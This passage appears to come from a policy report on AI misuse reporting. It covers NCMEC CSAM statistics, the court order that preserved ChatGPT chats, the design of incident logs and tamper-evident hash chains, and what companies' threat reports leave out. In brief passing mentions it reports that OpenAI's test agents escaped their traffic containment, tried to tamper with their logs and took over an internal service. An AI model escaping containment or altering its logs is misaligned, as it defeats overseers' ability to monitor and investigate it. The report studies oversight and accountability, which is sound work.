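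The table combines the Amazon figure with the breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Except for Amazon's, the figures are minimums.

| Subject of the AI-linked report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, before withdrawals | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 |
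| Users trying to create CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chats | 3,000 |
| Unclear how AI was involved | 133,000 |

About 185,000 reports clearly concern what users did. If all the unclear reports do too, the total is about 318,000. Using the 1.5 million figure to measure AI misuse therefore overstates the number of reports about users by a factor of five to eight.

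The "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form is also unreliable. In her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn points out that it means different things at different companies.

### Counts by company

The companies' own figures cover different periods and services. xAI's count comes from an executive's letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Fernández, 2026), and Google's monthly count comes from *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026). Meta's comes from the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. The others come from the companies' transparency pages, including Anthropic's July 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026).

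| Company | Reports | Period | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | 2025 | All its services |
| Google | 53,000 | 30 days to August 2026 | All its services |
| xAI | Over 127,000 | January 1 to April 22, 2026 | Mainly users of its AI |
| OpenAI | 126,597 | January–June 2026 | Its own platforms |
| Anthropic | 15,079 | January–June 2026 | Its own services |
| Amazon | 26,500, after withdrawals | 2025 | Mostly its photo storage service |

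Google's 53,000 reports in one month would come to about 318,000 over six months, but this does not mean its chatbot is more dangerous than OpenAI's, because Google also runs email, file storage and YouTube. About 11% of the 53,000 reports included a file that Google's software had tagged as probably AI-generated, and the tag applies regardless of where the file was made.

Report counts also don't show how many people were reported. OpenAI says it may file several reports on the same user or image, and it counts supplements to earlier reports. xAI had to resubmit its past reports, more than 135,000 of them for 2025, and the resubmission covered 28,255 users. If those two figures describe the same reports, there were nearly five per user.

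### What a rise in reports shows

OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. No AI Lockout, a website that collects companies' enforcement figures, lists 107,817 for the second half of 2025, and the count for early 2026 was 17% higher.

Growth in users can explain only part of the first jump. Even if OpenAI's users had quadrupled that year, reports per user would still have risen about twentyfold. Either users behaved much worse, or new features gave them more ways to offend, or OpenAI got better at finding and reporting what was already there. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the counts alone.

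Online platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023, the year before the REPORT Act made them compulsory, and 105,877 in 2025. The crime is unlikely to have become 12 times as common in two years, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the law. This is good evidence that a legal duty to report can reveal hidden cases, though other things also changed in those years.

Better detection has a similar effect. In August 2026 Google announced that it now tags AI-generated CSAM automatically. At the rate of the first month it published, Google would tag about 70,000 reports a year. If Google did not mark such reports before and NCMEC counts them as AI-linked, the official figure for AI misuse will jump even if users' behavior does not change.

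Anthropic (2026) listed 613 pieces of content for the first half of 2025 and 5,005 for the second half. The count seems to have tripled in the next half-year, but Anthropic had switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content. OpenAI's totals for reports and pieces of content are almost the same, so Anthropic's increase may well be real.

Anthropic has also begun to split its reports by detection method, which is more useful. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 reports came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. A new classifier can suddenly raise the total even if abuse has not increased. Hash matches per million uploaded images would be a steadier measure of abuse, as long as the list of known images did not grow much, but Anthropic does not publish the number of uploads.

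xAI's figures show another trap. It filed about 370 reports a day in 2025 and about 1,130 a day in early 2026, apparently a threefold rise. But it finished resubmitting its old reports by January 10. If it counted many of them again, the real rise could be much smaller.

### Reports the police cannot use

Police could not use any of Amazon's 1.1 million training-data reports because none identified a location or suspect. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg the volume raised many questions about where the data came from. If the reports had included source addresses and files, NCMEC might have quickly found that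 nearly all of them were wrong.

Other AI companies besides Amazon had this problem. More than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports were at first unusable because they had too little information about users. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, filed 2,838 reports, none with a usable location. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, was also on NCMEC's list of companies whose reports mostly lacked a usable location. Across the industry, NCMEC could not work out where the offense had happened for more than 10% of reports.

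These companies could file such reports without breaking the law, because the statute penalizes failing to report but lets companies decide what a report contains. Publicity changed their behavior. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's complaints about eight companies and asked for explanations. By August NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and xAI's reports now include account details and, where relevant, the prompts used to generate an image.

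Meta (2026) wrote that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reports. But the quick improvements suggest that companies could already have provided much of the missing information. A short list of required fields could have led them to report it years earlier, at least where they had the data.

### Extending the duty to other misuse

It is unusually easy to write a reporting law for CSAM because the image itself is illegal. A provider does not need to know why a user has it, and software can recognize a known image by its hash. By contrast, there is no list of forbidden programs to match a password stealer's code against, and a reviewer has to judge whether the user is a thief or a hired security tester.

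Even with illegal images, false flags can far outnumber true ones, as in the invented example about violent users. If Amazon scanned two billion items, its software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, yet nearly all its flags were wrong. The wrongly flagged files came from the public web, so these mistakes did not put customers under suspicion, whereas mistakes about chats would.

The parts of the current system that depend on context already work less well. Hash matching and the image classifier account for 97% of Anthropic's reports. Only 193 reports concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, either because such cases are rare or because they are hard to spot. NCMEC found problems of consistency and quality in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, about four-fifths of all the reports NCMEC received in those two categories.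 Many of the reports produced under the law did not help the police.

Congress has considered a similar duty for drug crimes. The proposed Cooper Davis Act would require providers to report drug offenses and forbid them from deliberately avoiding knowledge of violations. Park (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that this would encourage companies to run large automated searches, which raises new Fourth Amendment questions. A law on AI misuse would face the same choice. It could leave monitoring optional, which would reward companies that monitor less, or require it, which could make the evidence inadmissible.

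Other features would transfer more easily: a single recipient, legal protection for honest reports, and a retention period that begins when the company files. A one-year hold would keep the chats of the man with the password stealer available while the hospital worked out what had happened. A new law should also require companies to have a person review each flag, include basic information in every report, and publish how many reports they later withdraw.

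The constitutional problem is smaller when the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic found its agents' break-ins by searching the records of its own tests, which contain no customer's private conversations. Lawmakers could require such searches with much less risk of making a provider an agent of the police.

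## The ChatGPT preservation order and the privacy cost of logs

The CSAM law requires a provider to preserve material only after it has filed a report. A logging duty for AI incidents would have to begin earlier and cover everyone's chats, because nobody knows at the time which ones will matter. In a copyright case, a US court imposed such a duty on OpenAI for 136 days in 2025.

### What OpenAI had to keep

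The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers have since joined in. They object to their articles being used in training, and several also allege that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who haven't paid for them. Users' chats could be evidence for the second claim. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve all chats, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize those that users wanted deleted.

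By May OpenAI had not committed to doing so, and the publishers argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy laws might require deletion.

OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. It also erases traffic from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models, after 30 days. The order suspended both rules. VentureBeat reported that even "temporary" chats, which disappear from the user's screen when closed, stayed on OpenAI's servers.

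OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and ordinary API customers. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. So were businesses with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. A safety law with the same exemptions would miss much of the risk, since a business customer's agent can do as much damage as a consumer's chat.

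### Do people delete the evidence?

In June, OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to cancel the order. It argued that the tens of billions of chats it already held were more than enough for a representative sample, and that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant by the publishers' own estimate. It said full compliance would take months of engineering work and break a promise to users, who had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and business plans on the understanding that they could delete what they wrote.

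The publishers' case depended on the claim that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete their chats, so a sample of the surviving chats would understate the infringement. OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence for this, and that it could not apply to API customers, who have no way to delete particular logs. OpenAI seems right about the API, but Wang had kept the API in the order anyway.

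On June 26 Stein left the order in place. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is much stronger for dangerous misuse, because the man with the password stealer has far more reason to hide what he did than someone who has read a free newspaper article.

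Wang had asked for a way to test the theory by comparing deleted chats with retained ones. In August she approved a plan to sample the chats marked for deletion (MLex, *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge*, 2025). The result would help anyone designing a retention law, but neither side appears to have published it.

### From everyone to 89 domains

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, ended the order by agreement and allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI says the remaining data is from April to September. It probably starts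 in April because it includes chats that users had deleted in the month before the order but OpenAI had not yet erased.

OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts associated with 89 web domains, wherever the users are. Many of the domains belong to small news sites, which the publishers presumably suspect of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles. The court began by preserving everyone's chats and ended with a short list of accounts chosen for a reason. A safety regulator could limit preservation to a similarly targeted list from the start.

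### The demand for 20 million chats

The preservation order required OpenAI only to store chats, but the publishers also wanted to read some. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. Once OpenAI compresses old chats, it can see only limited metadata, such as the date, so it cannot find every chat that mentions *The New York Times* without first decompressing billions of them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million chats would take about 12 weeks.

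In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected in November, saying the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the chats might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 chats. OpenAI had offered to search the sample for relevant chats. It also warned that removing names does not make a chat anonymous, because people describe their own lives in the text.

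Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. Stein rejected the privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied.

On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered. These chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may contain more copied articles.

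The parties still disagree about the quality of the evidence. The publishers allege in a July motion, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of chats, making them unsearchable, and redacted the 20 million so heavily that they became "unusable". OpenAI has denied destroying data because of the lawsuit. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial.

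The 20 million chats came from those OpenAI had stored under its ordinary policy. As far as is known, no outsiders have seen the deleted chats it kept under the preservation order. Far more private conversation has therefore reached outsiders because of OpenAI's ordinary policy than because of the order.

### What an incident log needs

A court looking for copied articles needs little more than the text of a chat. An incident investigator also needs to know who was responsible, what the model did outside the chat, and when the provider found out.

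| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | When did it happen, and did the report meet the deadline? |
| Account | Who was using the model, and what else did they do with it? |
| Model version | Which model has the fault, and who else is using it? |
| Prompt | Did the user ask for this, or did the model do it unprompted? |
| Output | Did the model help or refuse? |
| Tool calls | Which outside systems did the model touch, and what did it do there? |
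| Flag | When did the provider's monitoring first pick it up? |
| Reviewer's decision | Who at the company knew, and why did they act or not act? |

The prompt, the output and most of a tool call are content, and the rest is metadata. The last two fields are more about the company than its customer, so keeping them intrudes less on users' privacy. A company with something to hide would want to lose these two fields first, because a regulator would need them to settle disputes about the date of discovery, such as the one over OpenAI's alerts in May, June and July 2026.

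### One incident under three designs

GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve. The three basic options are to keep everything, to keep only metadata, and to keep the full content only once something is flagged.

Suppose the man works on his password stealer from March 1 to 3, 2027, and deletes his chats on March 4. On June 1 the hospital finds the program on one of its servers and asks the provider whether its model wrote it. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary rules, an unflagged chat would have been gone by April 3. The table shows what the provider would still have under each design if it keeps records for a year.

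| Design | If the classifier flagged the chats | If it missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | All eight fields | All but the flag and the reviewer's decision |
| Keep metadata only | Time, account, model version, flag, decision | Time, account, model version |
| Keep content after a flag | All eight fields | Nothing |

If the provider keeps everything and the logs are searchable, it can find the man's account by looking for a distinctive line of the program. If the logs are compressed like OpenAI's, the search could take months, and the passwords would be on sale long before it finished.

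With metadata alone, the provider cannot connect any of the millions of accounts active in early March to the program. If the police find a suspect by other means, they can use the records to confirm that he spent three evenings using the model.

Metadata is more useful for investigating agents. If an agent had broken into the hospital directly, a record of the addresses it contacted would let investigators identify the run in minutes. An address also reveals much less than a conversation, although a list of every site an agent visited for someone could expose an illness or a job search.

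Keeping content only after a classifier flags it intrudes least on ordinary users' privacy, but it loses the content of any incident the classifier misses. This is a serious weakness because those are the incidents investigators most need to understand. The design also gives providers a reason to flag less.

A reasonable compromise would combine them. A provider could keep metadata and the addresses agents contact for six months, content for 30 days after deletion, and flagged content for two years. It would also freeze the relevant records whenever an outsider reports an incident. In the hospital case, the evidence would still be lost if the classifier had missed the man. Keeping deleted content for 120 days would save it, but every user's deleted chats would stay on file four times as long to help investigators solve a small number of cases.

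The compromise can be much stricter for a company's own tests because they don't put customers' privacy at risk. Providers could keep full logs of these tests for several years with little expense beyond storage.

### Current retention periods

Most providers already keep nearly everything unless the customer objects. The ChatGPT and API retention periods below come from OpenAI's October 2025 terms, and the Gemini periods come from Google's 2025 privacy notice.

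| Service | Ordinary period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | If needed for legal or security reasons, with no stated limit |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators decide, then up to 30 days | If the law requires |
| OpenAI API | 30 days | If the law requires |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | None | None |
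| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 |
| Gemini, consumer app | 18 months by default | Chats read by human reviewers, up to 3 years |

Google stores human-reviewed chats separately from the user's account, which protects the user but makes the records much less useful for tracing anyone. OpenAI's terms give no fixed retention period for flagged chats.

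Without zero data retention, a hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model, because the provider would store its clients' secrets. But if an agent run by a customer with zero retention causes damage, the provider has no record of it, and investigators must rely on whatever the customer chose to keep. Anthropic's 30-day minimum retention period for its strongest models appears to rule out zero retention for them. Starting with those models seems sensible because they can do the most harm.

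The share of evidence that survives depends on two things: how often monitoring flags harmful chats, and how often users delete the ones it misses. If *f* is the share flagged and *d* is the share of the remaining chats that users delete, the share still available after a few months is

*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose monitoring flags 60% of harmful chats. If people who misuse the model delete 10% of the rest (*d* = 0.1), 96% of the evidence survives. If they delete 80%, only 68% survives. On the API, all unflagged chats are deleted after 30 days, so *d* is 1 and 60% survives. Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, and the unpublished test of deleted chats in the *Times* case concerned copyright. But a provider could quickly measure *d* for its own flagged accounts, and a regulator could ask for that figure before requiring providers to keep everyone's deleted chats.

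### Tying an agent to an account

A complete log does not help a victim who, like the Philadelphia police, cannot tell which provider to ask. An identifying label on an agent's traffic can solve this, and providers can design it so that outsiders can check it but cannot trace it to a person:

1. The provider gives each agent run a random identifier and records which account started it.
2. When the agent contacts a website, the provider's software adds the identifier and a digital signature, which only the provider can produce.
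3. The website checks the signature against a key that the provider has published, and stores the identifier in its own logs.
4. If something goes wrong, the website's owner sends the identifier to the provider, which looks up the account.

The website's operator can see that the visitor is an agent and which company runs it, but not who the customer is. Using a new identifier for every run also prevents operators from tracking a customer across sites. An internet standard for signing web requests already exists, so the technical work is modest.

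The provider has to add the signature where the agent cannot remove it, such as at a gateway that handles all of the agent's traffic. Even a gateway would have been of limited use at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment that was supposed to contain their traffic. Agents also start other agents, so each new one needs to carry its parent's identifier. Otherwise, with 1,200 agents exchanging messages, as in OpenAI's test, an investigator would have to work out by hand which agent started which.

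Responsibility is harder to establish when a business stands between the provider and the user. If a travel company builds a booking agent on the API, the provider can identify only the travel company. To make users traceable, the company would have to pass along a code for each customer and keep the list that connects codes to names. Tracing an account to a person also depends on how well the provider checks identity, since someone can open an account with a stolen credit card. The real-name verification that Chinese rules require makes this harder, but it also lets the state identify people who ask chatbots politically sensitive questions. A reasonable compromise is to verify identity only for customers who want to run agents with broad access to the internet.

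Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, escape all of this, because there is no provider in the middle to sign anything.

### Making changes to a log visible

Investigators also need to be able to trust the logs. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs, and a company facing a large fine also has reasons to edit its logs. It is fairly easy to make such changes detectable, even though it is hard to prevent them.

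The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different number. Each entry in the log gets a hash computed from its own record and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is the hash function. Editing the record for July 5 changes its hash and every hash after it.

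A company that controls the whole log could still edit a record and recompute everything that follows. To prevent this, it can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, at the end of each day. The hash is a short number, and the regulator can't learn anything about any chat from it. If there is a dispute a year later, the regulator recomputes the chain and checks whether the numbers match.

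A variant called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. It lets a company prove that a single record is genuine without showing the others. For a day with a billion records, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

A company can delete chat records and still keep its log tamper-evident. It combines each record with a secret random value and puts only the hash of the two in the chain. When the retention period ends, it destroys the record and the random value. The hash stays, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can work out from it what the chat contained.

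None of this helps with events that the company never logged or logged falsely. Numbering the entries at least exposes gaps. The log should also be on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits, and the agents should not be able to access its passwords.

### The limits in EU law

The "storage limitation" principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. The regulation sets no number of days, so a provider has to justify its own retention period. It can easily defend keeping a chat flagged as an attempted cyberattack for two years, but would struggle to defend keeping everyone's deleted chats that long in case one of them turns out to matter.

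A company may also keep data because the law requires it, but the requirement has to come from EU or national law, so an order from a New York judge does not qualify. This put OpenAI in a difficult position in 2025 and probably explains why the final agreement released most European data first.

An EU retention law would face a further obstacle. In April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. The directive also did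 not require a court or independent body to approve access to the records.

A law requiring providers to keep every chat would cover content as well as metadata, so it would go further than that directive and very likely fail in court. The metadata-only design resembles the directive and would need a short retention period, a narrow purpose and independent approval of access. Later rulings have let governments require targeted retention, and general retention of internet addresses for a limited time. Keeping content after a flag looks closest to what the court allows, provided the flags are reasonably accurate.

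The comparison is inexact because the 2014 case concerned records kept for the police, whereas a provider's logs can also reveal faults in its product. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems and relevant events. This intrudes on privacy much less than storing every chatbot user's conversations.

### Theft, court orders and state access

OpenAI warned the court that keeping deleted chats for longer would create new risks of data breaches. The number of deleted chats at risk grows in proportion to how long they are kept. If users delete 100 million chats a day, a provider that erases them after 30 days holds three billion at any time. One that keeps them for a year holds 36.5 billion, so a single breach could expose about 12 times as many. AI companies' own systems are not especially secure either, as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal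 service showed.

Governments are a smaller risk so far in the United States, where agencies seldom ask OpenAI for the content of chats. But chats kept for safety would be available to any later government with a warrant, including one interested in political opinions or abortions. A retention law should be judged partly by what the least scrupulous future user of the logs could do with them.

Encryption, the standard defense against theft, protects a stolen disk. But a provider that holds the key can still be ordered to use it, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may get the key too. Giving half the key to an independent trustee would help with both problems, but it would slow down investigations and stop the provider from searching its old logs on its own initiative, which is how Anthropic found its break-ins.

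OpenAI restricted access to the chats it held under the order to a "small, audited" legal and security team. This is a good defense against curious employees, especially if every access is recorded in a tamper-evident log, but it doesn't protect the chats from court demands. For that, Sam Altman proposes an "AI privilege", which would treat conversations with a chatbot somewhat like those with a doctor or lawyer. A broad privilege would also keep the man's chats from the hospital, so it would need an exception for people the user harmed.

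Deleting logs on a schedule is the only protection that works against thieves, courts and governments alike, because none of them can take data that no longer exists. But deletion also destroys evidence, and a judge can suspend it, as happened in 2025 through a two-page order in a case to which almost none of the affected users were parties.

A retention law could reduce that risk by limiting who may use the logs it requires. A clinic could obtain the logs of an agent that broke into its computers, but a newspaper could not search the retained logs for copied articles. The *Times* would fairly object that copyright owners have rights too, but it could still ask for chats that a provider keeps for its own purposes, which is where the 20 million chats came from.

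## Company reports on misuse and what they leave out

Outsiders rarely see a provider's logs, so most of what the public knows about flagged misuse comes from reports that companies choose to publish. These "threat reports" describe a few cases in detail. Companies also publish some very large totals, such as the number of accounts they ban, but dividing the number of described cases by one of these totals does not give a disclosure rate.

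### How often the reports appear

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. The June 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described 10 cases, including a likely job scam from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. Further editions followed in October 2025 and February 2026, but later reports have been narrower. The June 2026 report covered two Chinese influence campaigns, and the August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covered a single set of accounts. The October report described one Russian and one Iranian operation.

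Anthropic publishes less often. It issued reports in March, August and November 2025, then none in this series until September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, covers nine months of activity in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers).

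Google's reports differ in that they can include attackers who never used its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) came out in November 2025 as an update to a January analysis, and new editions followed in February and May 2026. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on Gemini use, Google's own research, and break-ins that its security firm, Mandiant, investigated for clients. A count of Google's cases would therefore not show how much misuse Google had flagged on its own service.

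### How companies choose cases

Anthropic says that it picks "the most notable and novel threat activity" for its reports and that these cases are not typical. The man who wanted a hospital's passwords would almost certainly not appear in them, because another password stealer is not novel, even if it does as much harm as the first.

What OpenAI chooses to report seems to depend partly on the subject. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two campaigns that hardly anyone noticed. In one, accounts posing as Americans complained that AI data centers were raising electricity prices. The other criticized US tariffs, and OpenAI linked it to a network that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI considered the cases significant because the operators were testing messages against American AI infrastructure. The findings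 may well be right, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centers and in its own reputation. It might not have reported a campaign of the same size about farm subsidies.

How a company finds cases also affects which ones it reports. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Leads from partners are probably skewed toward groups that other investigators already follow.

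Readers can't use the reports to follow trends in misuse. OpenAI's reports of June, August and October 2026 describe only influence operations, while Anthropic's September report also covers espionage and extortion. This difference does not mean that criminals prefer Claude for hacking and ChatGPT for propaganda.

### What detail the reports give

The reports are strongest on methods. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware if they had. The group also took control of hotel guest Wi-Fi systems to attack guests' devices. Anthropic names the malware, which helps defenders look for it.

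The same case study doesn't give the number of accounts involved, the date when Anthropic first flagged the group, or whether Anthropic warned the organizations. A security team can learn a lot from it, but a regulator could not use it to judge how quickly Anthropic acted. Another case in the report gives some indication of how long the misuse lasted, which is rare. Extortionists stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, though it is unclear whether the AI provider noticed during that time.

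OpenAI's June report is also useful because it records what the model did. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. But when a user asked for help designing a system to monitor online opinion, it gave roughly 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data.

### The October 2026 report

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two campaigns. In one, Russian operators appear to have controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. According to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used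 AI journalists, think tanks*, the government had to deny the claim.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. Few score above 2, but OpenAI gave its first 5 to the Russian campaign and a 4 to the Iranian articles.

Much of the evidence came from reports that the Russians wrote to their superiors, which was their main use of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared these reports with news stories and official denials, but it warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that using ChatGPT for the reports helped get them caught. If they had written the reports without it, OpenAI would have seen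 only a small part of the operation, because it rarely saw them use ChatGPT for the propaganda itself. The first rating of 5 may therefore reflect an unusually good view of one group more than a rise in successful campaigns.

OpenAI told both the public and the relevant authorities about the campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the fake journalists' articles. Reporters identified two of the outlets, the community section of the US site Daily Kos and the British site Middle East Monitor. NBC News found at least 21 of the articles on Middle East Monitor, which has since removed the fake journalists' pages. Press accounts don't mention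 whether OpenAI privately warned any editors.

The earliest of the Iranian articles appeared in July 2025, so the campaign ran for more than 14 months before OpenAI exposed it. The coverage doesn't show how much of that delay was OpenAI's, because it omits when the activity was first flagged and how many accounts were involved. California's law would not have required OpenAI to report either campaign to anyone.

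### Dividing cases by bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every half-year, along with the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Anthropic published two threat reports in the second half of 2025. The August report (Anthropic, 2025) includes at least four case studies of fraud, among them a romance-scam bot and a store selling stolen payment cards. The November report describes a single espionage campaign. Together they cover at least five cases, compared with 1.45 million banned accounts. Five cases would be one for every 290,000 bans, and even 50 would be only one for every 29,000.

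The two numbers count different things. A case is a person or group, and one fraud ring can open thousands of accounts. Comparing the numbers therefore doesn't give a disclosure rate or show that Anthropic hid nearly all its incidents.

Most of Anthropic's bans are probably for minor violations, though the company doesn't break them down by reason. The total includes people who broke its terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, so it counts a student in such a country who connects through another one for homework help the same as a spy.

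The reports and the ban counts also cover different periods. The August report came out in the second month of the half-year, so it must mostly describe activity from before that half-year. Anthropic published no report in the series in the first half of 2026, so dividing cases by bans for that period would give zero cases for 11.4 million bans, even though the September report described misuse from those months.

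Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025 it described the total as bans for breaking its usage policy, and by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. If the count widened too, that could explain some of the doubling in late 2025, but it can't explain the nearly eightfold rise that followed, for which Anthropic gives no reason.

The appeals suggest that many of the new bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 3.3% of appealed bans in late 2025 and 10.6% in early 2026. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, that would be 1.2 million accounts, though the real number is probably lower because innocent users have more reason to appeal.

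An outsider would need to know how many serious cases Anthropic confirmed to calculate its disclosure rate. Five published cases would be half the total if it confirmed 10 in late 2025 but only 1% if it confirmed 500, and the number of bans is consistent with either total.

OpenAI's statistics page doesn't give a total for banned accounts, so even this crude division is impossible. It does report that in the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts in response to 62 government requests, and other data on 307 accounts in response to 146. Like the emergency requests, these figures mostly reflect whom governments already suspected.

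### Sharing out of public view

Companies may privately share cases that they leave out of their public reports. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which lets it decide case by case. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a count of the cases it shares this way.

The AI companies also have a formal agreement to share information with each other. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had signed it by March 2025. The six taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

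- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorized access to them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

This could help with the man who gets banned and opens an account with a competitor. If he used a new jailbreak, his first provider could share the method, and perhaps information about him, but isn't required to. Fake journalists don't fit any of the three categories unless they also manipulate the model. The Forum has arranged briefings for members on OpenAI's threat reports, so they may hear about the influence campaigns that OpenAI discloses publicly.

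The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including better monitoring, model testing and safety research, but not warning a victim or telling a regulator. If Google learned through the Forum about a flaw that endangered hospitals, it could fix its own model, but it is unclear whether it could tell the hospitals.

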